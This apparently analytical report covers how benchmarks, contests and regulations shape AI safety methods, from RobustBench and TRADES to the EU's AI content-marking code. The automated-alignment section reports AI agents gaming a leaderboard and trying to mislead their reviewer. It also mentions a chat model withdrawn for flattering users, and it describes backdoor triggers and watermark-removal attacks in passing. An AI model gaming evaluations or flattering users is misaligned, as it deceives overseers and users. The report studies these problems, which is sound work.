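RobustBench standardized the test by running four attacks in sequence and counting a picture as safe only if all four fail. One of them doesn't use gradients, so hiding the gradient doesn't stop it. The defence's inventors don't need to tune the attacks, and the organisers run the evaluation themselves. They also invite outsiders to attack the entries and publish any lower score that results. Unlike earlier contests on adversarial examples, which had deadlines, the leaderboard stays open.

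To make one test work for everyone, the organisers excluded three kinds of defence that they could not test reliably with standard attacks: those with zero gradients, those with random steps and those that optimize for each picture. Croce and colleagues admit that this could bias the leaderboard, because a good defence of an excluded kind would not appear on it and researchers might then lose interest in that kind. Croce and colleagues promised to lift the restrictions if somebody found a reliable test.

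The threat model is also narrow, since it covers only small pixel changes. Croce and colleagues call resistance to these changes necessary but not sufficient. An attacker could also rotate the picture, shift its colours or put a sticker on the object itself. RobustBench has a separate leaderboard for ordinary damage to pictures, but it doesn't measure resistance to attacks, because no attacker chooses the damage.

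### How TRADES became a research default

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, developed TRADES from a simple observation. An attacker can succeed in two ways: the classifier may already be wrong, or it may be right but so close to changing its mind that a small push is enough. So

robust error = natural error + boundary error,

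where natural error is the share of unaltered examples it gets wrong, and boundary error is the share it gets right but that a permitted change would flip.

Reducing one kind of error can increase the other. Zhang and colleagues imagine a line cut into short segments whose correct labels alternate between positive and negative. An attacker can move any point by the length of one segment. A classifier that labels every original point correctly has no natural error, but the attacker can always move a point into the next segment, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that labels everything positive is wrong half the time, but moving a point never changes its output, so its robust error is also 50%.

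TRADES lets the user choose a compromise. During training, the network tries to reduce

error on the original picture + β × the largest change in its output that the attacker can cause.

A larger β gives more weight to robustness. The entry based on this method beat about 2,000 others in the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge. Attackers had to alter pictures 11.41% more, on average, to fool it than to fool the runner-up.

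By the time RobustBench appeared, researchers routinely tested new attacks on TRADES models, which Croce and colleagues described as widely accepted and thoroughly tested. They also warned that some attacks might be overfitted to these few models. Researchers still use TRADES. *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster training, includes it among its comparisons and sets β to 6, the value TRADES's inventors recommend for CIFAR-10.

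It has a weakness that its contest didn't reveal. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained networks repeatedly with the same settings and different random starting points. They used CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, and tested the networks with both a common gradient attack and the four attacks used by RobustBench:

| Training run | Accuracy on original pictures | Under the common attack | Under the four attacks |
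|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 53.6% | 24.4% | 20.3% |
| Unstable | 55.9% | 28.7% | 10.4% |

The unstable network had learned to hide its gradient. It also looked better on the first two measures, so a researcher who trained several networks and kept the one that scored best under the common attack would have chosen the worse one.

With β at 3, this happened in seven of ten runs at Li and colleagues' usual settings. With β at 6, it happened in at most one run in ten. The flaw is therefore fairly easy to avoid, and the RobustBench attacks expose it.

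TRADES does not meet the test for premature lock-in. Several groups have published improved versions, and a researcher can change the training formula without replacing much else. There is also little sign that TRADES spread far beyond research. One likely reason is that robust classifiers make more mistakes on ordinary pictures, and few companies would accept a worse product to stop an attack they may never face. *VanillaBench* (2026) found that newer robust models have narrowed the accuracy gap but that it is still substantial, especially on harder datasets such as CIFAR-100.

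The test may be harder to replace than the method. *VanillaBench* describes RobustBench as the most widely used benchmark of its kind, and researchers who use a more realistic threat model can't compare their results with those reported on RobustBench.

Defences for language models have had the same problem. In 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that most of the published defences they examined failed under stronger testing. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, a paper on a large public contest, reports that attacks were almost completely successful against every agent tested.

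### Deepfakes and hidden backdoors

The Deepfake Detection Challenge gave its entrants a harder test than the one they had practised on. Facebook and its partners ran it from December 2019 to March 2020, with $1 million in prizes for software that could detect face swaps in videos. Teams trained their programs on more than 100,000 clips made with paid actors. They could check their scores on a public test of 4,000 similar clips, but a hidden test of 10,000 clips, half of them from the internet, decided the winners.

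According to Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020), the best accuracy on the public test was 82.56%. A program by the engineer Selim Seferbekov, which had ranked fourth on that test, won on the hidden test with 65.18% accuracy. The next four winners had ranked 37th, 6th, 10th and 17th on the public test. None of the 2,114 teams reached 70% on the hidden test.

The organisers ranked entries by log loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the program gave to the correct answer. Lower scores are better, and confident mistakes are penalized heavily. A program that answers 50% every time scores 0.69. The winner scored 0.198 on the half of the hidden test made up of clips produced for the contest and 0.661 on the half made up of clips from the internet (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020, *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset*). By the same formula,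 these scores correspond to typical probabilities of 82% and 52% for the correct answer.

The winner was somewhat more useful on real videos than the 52% figure suggests. Log loss also penalizes overconfidence, even when a program ranks the videos sensibly. Given one fake and one genuine video from the internet, the best programs rated the fake as more suspicious about 73% of the time. Dolhansky and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that training on the contest data helps with real deepfakes, but the programs were still far from reliable.

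The test also favoured the entrants by including an unrealistically high share of fakes. Half of its clips were fake, whereas Dolhansky and colleagues suggest that fewer than one video in a million may be a deepfake on a real platform. Suppose a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of genuine videos. Among a million videos with one fake, it would probably catch the fake but also raise about 10,000 false alarms. Dolhansky and colleagues therefore reported a second measure that counted each false alarm 100 times, and performance was much worse on it.

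The Jerusalem Post's *Identifying 'deepfakes' remains major challenge in cyberspace* reports that Facebook already had a detector in use, which it was developing separately and keeping secret to stop people from studying how to evade it. The company did not simply install the contest winner. Lomnitz and Hampel-Arias, of the technology group IQT Labs, described plans to build top entries into a platform called FakeFinder. Nobody seems to have made the winning program a standard, and the hidden test had given everyone good reason not to rely on it alone.

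*Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (2026) describes a more recent contest with steadier results. Each team was allowed one submission on the public test set, and the ranking changed little when the organisers ran the leading programs on a private set. This is good evidence that the leaders had not tuned their programs to the public test, but weaker evidence that the programs would catch new kinds of fakes.

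Another long-running contest concerned backdoors, or trojans, which someone plants in an AI model so that it behaves normally until a trigger, such as a certain word, makes it misbehave. The American intelligence research agency IARPA paid teams to build detectors and scored them in repeated rounds on models they had not examined. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. One looks for unusual statistics in a model's parameters. It is quick but works poorly on large models. The other searches for an input that sets off the backdoor, which takes much more computing but was arguably more successful.

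Techniques that worked on image classifiers often failed on language models until their teams had done a lot more work. Even within one kind of model, the tests could cover very little. In a 2021 image round, the settings the evaluators studied allowed about 900 million models, and they could analyse around 300. Some models also had "natural" trojans, weaknesses that nobody had planted but that an attacker could exploit in the same way. A detector trained to recognise deliberate tampering could easily miss them.

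The scoring rule also caused trouble. Early rounds used a version of log loss, so some teams kept their detectors' answers close to 50% to limit the penalty for mistakes. The organizers switched to a measure of how well a detector ranked tampered models above clean ones. Reese and colleagues advised organizations to combine several kinds of protection and did not recommend any one winning detector as a standard. They called large language models an unsolved problem.

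### The default that didn't win a contest

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) became a default training method without any contest. In RLHF, people choose the better of two answers from a language model. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers that the second model rates highly.

Christiano and colleagues introduced the modern version of reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2017, testing it on video games and simulated robots. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. OpenAI used similar training for ChatGPT later that year, and other companies soon followed. Meta, for example, collected more than 1.4 million human comparisons for its Llama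 2-Chat models.

Companies had a commercial reason to adopt RLHF because it made their products more pleasant and useful, so it is hard to tell how much it spread as a safety method. OpenAI had also tested it on requests from its own customers, which was a more realistic trial than most contest winners go through.

These trials were still poor at detecting flattery. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so a model trained to please its judges may learn to flatter them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users, and said the company had relied too much on short-term feedback. Researchers had warned about the problem years earlier, but it was still hard to remove.

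RLHF has proved at least partly replaceable. Many developers now use direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on people's choices between answers without building a second model to predict those choices. They can keep the same data and much of the same software. The idea of optimizing for people's preferences has lasted.

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues argue that this idea confuses safety with general ability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning, then computed the single scale on which the models differed most. This scale captured about 71% of the variation, so they treated a model's position on it as its overall capability. They then checked whether more capable models also ranked higher on tests that developers use to measure safety or alignment.

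Scores on MT-Bench, where a language model grades conversations by standards meant to match human preferences, had a 78.7% correlation with capability. The correlation was 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two anonymous answers, and averaged 67.5% for the capability tests. Scores on both preference tests were also closely related to the amount of computing used to train the models. A company could therefore train a larger model and advertise its higher "alignment" score as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

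This is a strong objection to using these scores as evidence of safety progress, but the tests may still measure something relevant to safety, since a more capable model may be better at understanding what people want. The correlation also comes from comparing different models, so it can't be used to judge how a particular safety method changes a given model. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation would not make a benchmark good, since a useless test might also be unrelated to capability.

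A fairer test of a safety method would apply it to one model and check whether safety improves while capability stays about the same. Some recent research on automated alignment does this.

### Automated alignment research

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked AI agents to fix ten known problems in small open models with about two to seven billion parameters. The problems included deception, flattery, invented facts, social bias and revealing private information. The agents worked much like contestants, though this was not a public contest. For each problem, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed training methods and competed on a shared leaderboard for up to 48 hours. Each attempt could use about half an hour of training on one graphics chip.

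Three to five benchmarks measured each problem. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

Chen and colleagues combined these shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root. If a method closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average would be 60%, but the geometric mean would be zero. An agent therefore had to make progress on every benchmark to score above zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

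The agents made progress on all ten problems. To compare them with people, Chen and colleagues asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the problems. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic reports that on the deception problem, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers closed 20%.

The comparison was lopsided, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Each researcher had up to eight hours to write a proposal and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents could learn from every attempt. The best automated score was also the highest of about 150, so the winner's curse inflates it. The study does establish that agents can try many methods cheaply, at about $4 an hour against $150 for a human researcher, and that some of those methods work.

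The methods also passed several tests outside the contest-like part of the study. For every problem, the leading method improved the model on another benchmark that was hidden from the agents. Chen and colleagues then used the most promising methods to train models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the improvements held. They also had another AI system question the models over several turns and try to provoke bad behaviour. The trained models did better for almost every problem and conversation length.

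This is much better evidence than a leaderboard score, but even the largest model had at most about 33 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading commercial models. Each of the larger models also went through the training itself, so the result shows that the training method can be reused, not that a model stays safe as it becomes more capable. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive later training on other tasks.

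One attempt used a much stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for it, and the winning version scored 65% on a safety audit. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. Sonnet 5's solution used only about 2,400 examples. However, Sonnet 5 had been improving its results on that same audit, so the 65% is closer to a public leaderboard score than to a hidden test result. The early model had also received some alignment training beforehand.

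Failures that nobody measured are a bigger gap. The extra benchmarks tested the same ten problems in new ways, so they could not reveal other problems. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, the agents had only one benchmark to improve and the result did not carry over to others, which suggests how much the choice of tests matters. Fixing one problem can also make another worse. Chen and colleagues checked for this across the ten problems in the Opus experiment, but a method could still cause harm that none of the audits covered. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked on a task for days, so a half-hour training run and a short conversation would not reveal them.

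The agents also came to use a narrow range of methods. On flattery, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own less flattering answers, following one well-known earlier paper. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimization. The agents were not locked in, since they changed course on some problems when another approach scored better. But if many laboratories use similar agents that read the same papers and try to raise scores on the same benchmarks, the laboratories could all end up with the same method and share its flaws.

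Chen and colleagues found that agents tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score, in effect exploiting the winner's curse on purpose. Others tried to imitate the benchmark or mislead the reviewer. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as best came from detected cheating. But the reviewer was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so it may have missed tricks that the agents would not have recognised as wrong.

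Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, worry more about honest mistakes. Much alignment research involves judgements that no benchmark can score, such as whether a set of experiments gives good reason to trust a new model. They argue that agents could make systematic errors in this work that neither people nor other agents notice, which would leave developers confident in an unsafe model. Chen and colleagues chose problems with benchmarks partly to avoid this danger, so their success is little evidence about how agents would do on research that benchmarks can't score. It could also make people trust agents with that research too soon.

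### Is a narrow test better than none?

A narrow test can still be much better than relying on the inventor's claims. Before RobustBench, researchers could publish a defence that worked only against weak attacks, and readers had no easy way to tell. The deepfake contest produced no dependable detector, but it showed how poor the best ones were. If safety researchers waited for a test that covered every danger, they would have no way to discover that a method had failed.

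Facebook's chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, told Fortune (2020) that even a flawed detector could discourage less skilled people from posting deepfakes and reduce the work of human reviewers. Using such a detector is reasonable if the reviewers know how often it is wrong, but it becomes dangerous if a company cuts reviewers because the detector won a prize.

Some contests now reward better tests. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* describes SafeBench, which divided $250,000 among eight new safety benchmarks. The judges considered how clearly each benchmark assessed safety, how beneficial progress on it would be and how easy it was to score. One of the top winners was AgentDojo, which measures how useful and secure AI agents are under attack. According to Invariant Labs, which helped develop it, AgentDojo had attracted a lot of interest before it won, so the prize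 probably wasn't the main reason for its popularity.

The other main defence of narrow tests is that AI companies use several methods together. They typically train a model to refuse harmful requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and monitor how people use it. If three safeguards each miss 10% of attacks, and their failures are independent, only 0.1% of attacks get past all three.

The safeguards may not fail independently, though. Suppose the developers tuned all three on the same benchmark, and 5% of attacks get past all of them by exploiting something it left out. Each safeguard could still miss only 10% of attacks overall, but the system would miss at least 5%, which is 50 times the 0.1% expected if the failures were independent. Testing each safeguard separately would not reveal this. The developers would have to attack the whole system, preferably using testers who had not helped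 to choose the benchmark.

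## How do laws and standards turn a safety method into a requirement?

Developers can stop using TRADES or RLHF whenever they find something better, but they lose some of that freedom once regulators or customers expect a particular method, even if no law mentions it.

A method usually becomes an obligation gradually. Programmers put it in a free software library, which makes it easier to use than its rivals. An agency or trade body then recommends it in guidance, often because many people already use it, and experts later write it into a code of practice or a technical standard. Regulators accept compliance with that document as evidence that a company has met its legal duty, and buyers copy its terms into their contracts. (NIST's encryption winners skipped most of this and became formal standards almost immediately.)

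A voluntary document can eventually have much of the force of a law. DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026) warns that courts may use a detailed voluntary code as a yardstick for reasonable conduct. Somebody suing a company could argue that the code gave the company notice of what good practice required. Companies that sell in many countries may also prefer to follow one set of rules everywhere, and HSF Kramer's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content under the EU AI Act* (2026) expects that this could quickly turn such a code into a market standard.

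### Naming a technique or a result

The Gauge Act of 1846 required a specific technique, a fixed distance between the rails, whereas the Longitude Act specified a result and let inventors choose the method. An inspector could check a railway's gauge with a measuring rod, while testing Harrison's watch took two voyages and ended in a dispute. But under the Longitude Act, an inventor could earn a reward for a method that nobody had thought of when Parliament passed it.

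Often a law requires a result, and a less formal document lists techniques that will achieve it. Companies are free to use other techniques but may have little reason to try.

### NIST's contest for private synthetic data

Researchers want to study hospital and fire service records, but publishing them could expose the people in them, even without their names. One solution is to publish synthetic data, artificial records with the same statistical patterns as the real ones. In 2018 and 2019 NIST ran a contest for programs that generate such data. According to NIST's *2018 Differential Privacy Synthetic Data Challenge*, every entry had to satisfy differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much one person's record can affect the output.

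A program is differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ in one person's record, and for any set of possible outputs S,

P(output from the first is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(output from the second is in S) + δ.

A smaller ε means more privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. Topcoder's *TCO19 NIST Differential Privacy 2*, the rules for the second of three matches, set ε at 1, 0.1 and 0.01. If we ignore δ, one person's record could make any result at most 2.7, 1.11 or 1.01 times as likely, respectively.

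The winning team's approach, which McKenna, Miklau and Sheldon (2021), in *Winning the NIST Contest*, describe, has three steps:

1. **Select** some small tables of counts, called marginals, such as the number of emergency calls of each type in each district.
2. **Measure** those counts and add random noise to them.
3. **Generate** artificial records whose own counts match the noisy ones as closely as possible.

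The last step uses only the noisy counts, so it can't reveal anything more about the real records.

Small tables are necessary because large ones are mostly empty. If a dataset has 30 columns with ten possible values each, a table of every combination has 10³⁰ cells, and the noise would hide the few that contain anyone. A table for two columns has only 100 cells, but there are 435 such pairs. With the usual bell-shaped noise and a fixed privacy guarantee, the noise in each table grows with the square root of the number of tables measured. Measuring 29 well-chosen pairs instead of all 435 cuts the noise in each table to about a quarter.

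The organisers tested the entries similarly. For part of the score, they compared the real and synthetic data on random sets of three columns. They calculated the share of records with each combination of values in each dataset, then added up the absolute differences to get a total, d, between 0 and 2. The score was 1,000,000 × (1 − d/2). For example, with a single column, if 60% of real calls were medical and 40% were fires, but the synthetic data split them evenly, d would be 0.2 and the score 900,000. Later matches added tests on larger combinations of columns, and the last one also checked income inequality and the pay gap between men and women.

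This scoring suited programs that match small tables, but the contest was still a fairly serious trial. Contestants practised on public data for five weeks. The organisers then ran the contestants' programs on hidden data from other years or places, according to slides from the contest platform HeroX (2019). The organisers also reviewed the winners' privacy guarantees before paying them.

Methods based on marginals also did better than neural networks when teams had to run their programs, reversing the result of a preliminary contest for written proposals. In that contest, HeroX reports, a neural-network method won the top prize and a method based on marginals came second. McKenna's team was third in the first match but won the last with 902,307 points (Jeffrey, 2019, *Congratulations to the Winners in Match #3*). The runner-up, which also used marginals, scored 870,097. The only neural network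 in the top five came fifth with 541,494.

The winning program relied on the contest's public practice data to decide which tables to measure, and an organisation with unusual records may have no similar public data. McKenna and colleagues therefore built a more general version, MST, which uses part of its privacy allowance to choose the tables. They report that it performs comparably to the contest version.

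MST still loses some patterns because it links the columns in a tree, where only one path connects any two columns. If the tree links age to occupation and occupation to pay, the synthetic data will preserve the part of the relationship between age and pay that runs through occupation, but lose the rest. Some of the same researchers later developed AIM, which chooses tables in rounds, looking for ones that the current synthetic data matches badly.

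SmartNoise, a free library from the OpenDP project, includes the contest winner, MST, as well as AIM and several neural-network methods, and a programmer can switch between them by changing one name. NIST does not require any of them. Its 2025 guidelines on differential privacy explain how to evaluate a supplier's privacy guarantee and leave the choice of algorithm to the user. *SDNist* (2022) describes benchmark data and scoring tools that NIST developed from this contest and another in 2020, which make it easier to test new methods.

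### How the EU requires marks on AI content

The European Union has gone much further with marking AI-generated content, although no contest chose the techniques. Article 50(2) of its AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect it as artificial. The technical solutions must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". Providers may take account of costs, the type of content and the "generally acknowledged state of the art".

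The Act names a result, then, and the techniques appear in the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Six independent experts led the drafting, with more than 187 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments. For most content that can spread online, the code requires two layers of marking:

- **Signed metadata.** The provider records in the file that AI made or altered the content, then adds a digital signature. Anyone can check the signature to see whether somebody has changed the record.
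- **An invisible watermark.** The provider hides a pattern in the content itself, where it is harder to remove.

Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and very short text needs neither. Providers must also offer a way to detect their marks, normally free of charge.

A language model can watermark text by slightly favouring certain words as it writes. In one simple design, a secret key divides the vocabulary in half at each step, and the model picks from the favoured half more often than usual. A detector with the key then counts the favoured words. Suppose they make up 65% of a watermarked text. Ordinary text of 200 tokens (words or parts of words) would reach that share by chance only about once in 75,000 texts. But ordinary text of 40 tokens would reach it about once in 25 texts, which would lead to far too many false accusations.

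The code sets its threshold at 200 tokens. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that critics expect watermarks to make writing worse because they influence word choice. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts. Anthropic said in August that future Claude models would watermark their text with no practical effect on quality. Neither Bontcheva nor Anthropic is neutral, but the claim should be easy to test by asking readers to compare marked and unmarked answers.

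The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, and Jarovsky (2026) confirms in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that this grace period has ended. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small companies.

The code became the easiest way to demonstrate compliance after the European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged it adequate in July. Signing it is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive proof of compliance. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), authorities will mainly check whether signatories follow the code, while other companies should compare their measures with the code's and can expect more requests for information.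 By 18 November, the European Commission (2026) listed 103 signatories to the part for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Each document is revised in its own way:

| Document | Legal force | How it can change |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Binding | EU lawmakers pass an amendment |
| Commission guidelines | Non-binding interpretation | The Commission revises or withdraws them |
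| Code of practice | Voluntary, but recognised as a way to demonstrate compliance | The Commission's AI Office reviews it at least every two years and may arrange updates |

Even the Act can change; lawmakers amended it in 2026 to create the grace period. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, so the court could still decide that the code's measures fall short of what the Act requires or go beyond it.

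### How well do the marks survive?

The code's drafters accepted that in most cases no single technique meets all four of the Act's requirements, and that detectors for text watermarks may give misleading results. Providers may therefore restrict those detectors to verified experts such as regulators, journalists and researchers, so an ordinary reader may be unable to check a suspicious article. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, says that no current technical solution meets all four requirements.

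Metadata is easy to lose, since a screenshot creates a new file without it. Watermarks survive more handling, but a determined attacker can often remove them. A contest at the 2024 NeurIPS conference, *Erasing the Invisible*, invited teams to remove watermarks from images without damaging the images. The winners reported removing 95.7% of the watermarks with negligible loss of quality. Newer watermarks may be stronger, but under the code, providers are expected to consider this kind of attack.

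Marking a picture with both metadata and a watermark protects well against accidental removal, because a website that deletes the metadata may leave the watermark intact. It protects much less well against somebody who runs the picture through another image generator, which can remove both at once. A generator that complies with the law would add its own marks, so the attacker would choose one that doesn't comply.

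The Center for Data Innovation's *The AI Act's AI Watermarking Requirement Is a Misstep* (2024) points out that making a watermark more robust usually requires larger changes to the content, which can reduce its quality. This tradeoff is a good reason not to expect perfect watermarks, but it is a weak argument against using them at all, because many people who share AI images are not trying to hide the images' origin. In those cases, a watermark only has to survive ordinary copying.

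*Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025) examined 50 widely used image generators and found that only a minority of the providers watermarked adequately. EU law therefore turned a minority practice into a general duty before there was much evidence on how the marks would work at that scale.

### Can "state of the art" keep a rule up to date?

A law that refers to the state of the art is supposed to keep up with technology without being amended. The Commission's guidelines define the term as a developed stage of technical capability, based on "consolidated findings of science, technology and experience" and accepted as good practice. They exclude research that is still experimental, but require providers to adapt as the technology improves. If someone starts selling a much better watermark at a reasonable price, other providers may eventually have to match it.

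The code similarly requires two layers only "so long as" no single technique can meet the four requirements. A provider may use a different technique, or just one, if it can prove the result is at least as good.

The same words can also preserve current practice. Accepted good practice depends on what most companies do, and most large providers have now promised to do what the code describes. A company with a better method has to use recognised tests and benchmarks to show that it works at least as well, but these did not exist when the experts finished the code. Until they exist, the company may rely on its own documented tests, which the authorities can review. Its lawyers could reasonably prefer to keep the two familiar layers rather than argue with a regulator.

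The phrase "as far as this is technically feasible" can lower the standard too. If paraphrasing removes every affordable text watermark, a provider may comply by using one anyway. This is fair to the provider, who can't be expected to do the impossible. But the public may assume that a legally required watermark works better than it does, and treat unmarked text as human-written.

EU marking doesn't yet qualify as premature lock-in. The EU introduced the duty before anyone had agreed on how to measure success, but the code permits alternatives and companies are still developing them. Continued support for those alternatives will probably depend on how strictly authorities question the first company that uses one.

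### The case for naming techniques

Industry critics wanted the code to require only one layer and argued that the Act lets providers choose the technique. The Act's wording gives their argument some support, but there are good reasons for the code to be specific.

A list of measures gives companies certainty. A small company can follow it without hiring experts to work out what "robust" means. About half of the roughly 190 organisations that had signed either part of the code by the end of July were small, new companies.

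A rule that names a method is also easier to enforce. An inspector can check whether a file contains a valid signature, but can't test robustness without deciding which attacks to try and how many marks must survive. If a rule named only the result, each provider would have to choose its own test, as researchers who defended image classifiers did before RobustBench.

The strongest reason for a shared standard is interoperability, because a mark identifying AI-generated images is not much use if nobody else's software can read it. IPTC notes that fact-checkers have had to upload an image to each AI company's detector in turn. As with railway gauges, one adequate system that everyone shares may be more useful than several excellent ones that don't work together.

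The drawback is that only one standard may fit even a neutral description. The code doesn't name a metadata standard, but IPTC argues that only C2PA, an open standard for recording where content came from, fits the description. Because C2PA is open, no company can charge everyone else for using it, but a serious flaw in it would still affect most of the industry at once.

The code standardizes less for watermarks. Signatories must make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027, but they can keep different watermarks. They may agree on a common way to query one another's detectors, build a shared detector, or add a public signpost to each file that identifies the right detector. A provider could then replace its watermark without asking the others to change theirs, but the code requires any replacement detector to recognize content the provider has already marked.

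## How can a contest reward methods that work beyond its test?

Regulators and companies that adopt a contest winner rely on a test that someone else designed. Organisers can make that test a better guide to real use by changing the data, the attackers, the scoring or the number of winners. Nobody seems to have run the same contest with and without one of these changes, so the evidence comes from separate contests, simulations and theory. The evidence is strongest for using hidden test data from new sources and for having a second team run the winning entry, while the case for scoring entries on the condition where they perform worst is mostly theoretical.

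Most of these changes also make a contest more complicated, which is a drawback because the National Academies advise organisers to keep the rules simple and transparent as well as fair.

### Hidden tests from new sources

If the hidden test comes from the same source as the practice data, entrants can do well by learning the quirks of that source. CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), a contest held every two years since 1994, avoids this by using answers that nobody has published. Entrants predict the shape a protein folds into from its sequence of amino acids. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* describes how laboratories tell the organisers about structures they have not yet released, and the organisers give entrants only the sequences. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measured structures without knowing who made each prediction.

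In 2020 the contest-winning program AlphaFold2 often came close to the accuracy of laboratory experiments on single protein chains, according to *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*. Biologists have since used it in many discoveries, so it clearly worked beyond its test. But this is only one example, and AlphaFold2 was so good that a weaker test might have picked it too.

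A neighbouring field had more trouble with a fixed benchmark. *Generalization Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) studied programs that estimate how strongly a small molecule binds to a protein. Scores on the field's standard benchmark overstated how well the programs work on proteins they had not been trained on, and some of the recent progress may have been memorization.

Fresh answers are hard to get. *Protein Target Highlights in CASP16* reports that 56 laboratories in 15 countries offered 103 structures for the 2024 round, and few fields have so many outsiders willing to hold back their results. The organisers also have to keep the test difficult. For the 2026 round, CASP asked laboratories for structures that AlphaFold3, the newer version, predicts poorly. Such a test leaves room for progress, but it will make AlphaFold3 look worse than it is on ordinary proteins.

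In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, seven finalist teams built systems to find and repair security flaws in open-source software without human help. The contest tested the systems on newly planted flaws. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) explain in *SoK* that the organisers wrote most of the 63 scored flaws by hand so that language models could not have learned them in training. Together the systems found 54 of the flaws and repaired 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

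The software was real, so the systems could also find flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA first counted 18 of these. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 and found that the systems had repaired 12 of them. These finds are better evidence than the score that the methods work beyond the test, because the organisers had not known about the flaws.

Stanford's Predictive AI Evaluation Competition applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. Entrants write programs that predict whether an AI system will answer a question correctly, without running the system. Stanford AIMS Lab's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition at NeurIPS 2026* explains that the organisers randomly divided benchmarks between a public practice pool and a private test pool. This way, a program can't succeed just by learning what one benchmark's questions are like. Teams could submit code until November 20, 2026, according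 to Stanford AIMS Lab's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition is open*, so it is too early to know how useful the best programs will be.

### Limiting what the leaderboard reveals

Each score that contest organisers publish reveals a little about the hidden test's answers. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that uses this information and requires no skill. If every question has a yes-or-no answer, an entrant can submit many lists of random answers, keep those that score above 50%, and combine them by majority vote. The vote adds up each list's slight advantage over chance. On a test of 4,000 questions, 1,000 random lists would raise the public score to about 61%, but the combined list would still be right only half the time on new questions.

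Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the leaderboard repeats the old score. With a margin of one percentage point, an entrant can see at most about 100 improvements, however many entries they submit.

Let k be the number of submissions and n the number of test questions. On an ordinary leaderboard, the attack can produce an error that grows in proportion to √(k/n). Blum and Hardt proved that the Ladder's error is very unlikely to exceed a constant times

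(log(kn)/n)^(1/3).

When k rises from 100 to 10,000, √k grows tenfold, while the Ladder's limit with 4,000 questions grows by only about 11%. However, halving that limit takes roughly eight times as many questions, rather than the usual four.

Blum and Hardt also reran 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality, using a version of the Ladder that sets the margin automatically, and the ranking hardly changed. So the Ladder does little harm in an honest contest. It may also do little good there, since the photo contest had little overfitting, and Roelofs and colleagues later found little in most of the Kaggle contests they studied. The Ladder is more useful against cheats, but they can open extra accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the test data needed for a given accuracy then grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

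The Stanford organisers protect their test by drawing a new sample of the hidden data for feedback on each submission, then using one common sample for the final scores.

### Attackers who respond to each defence

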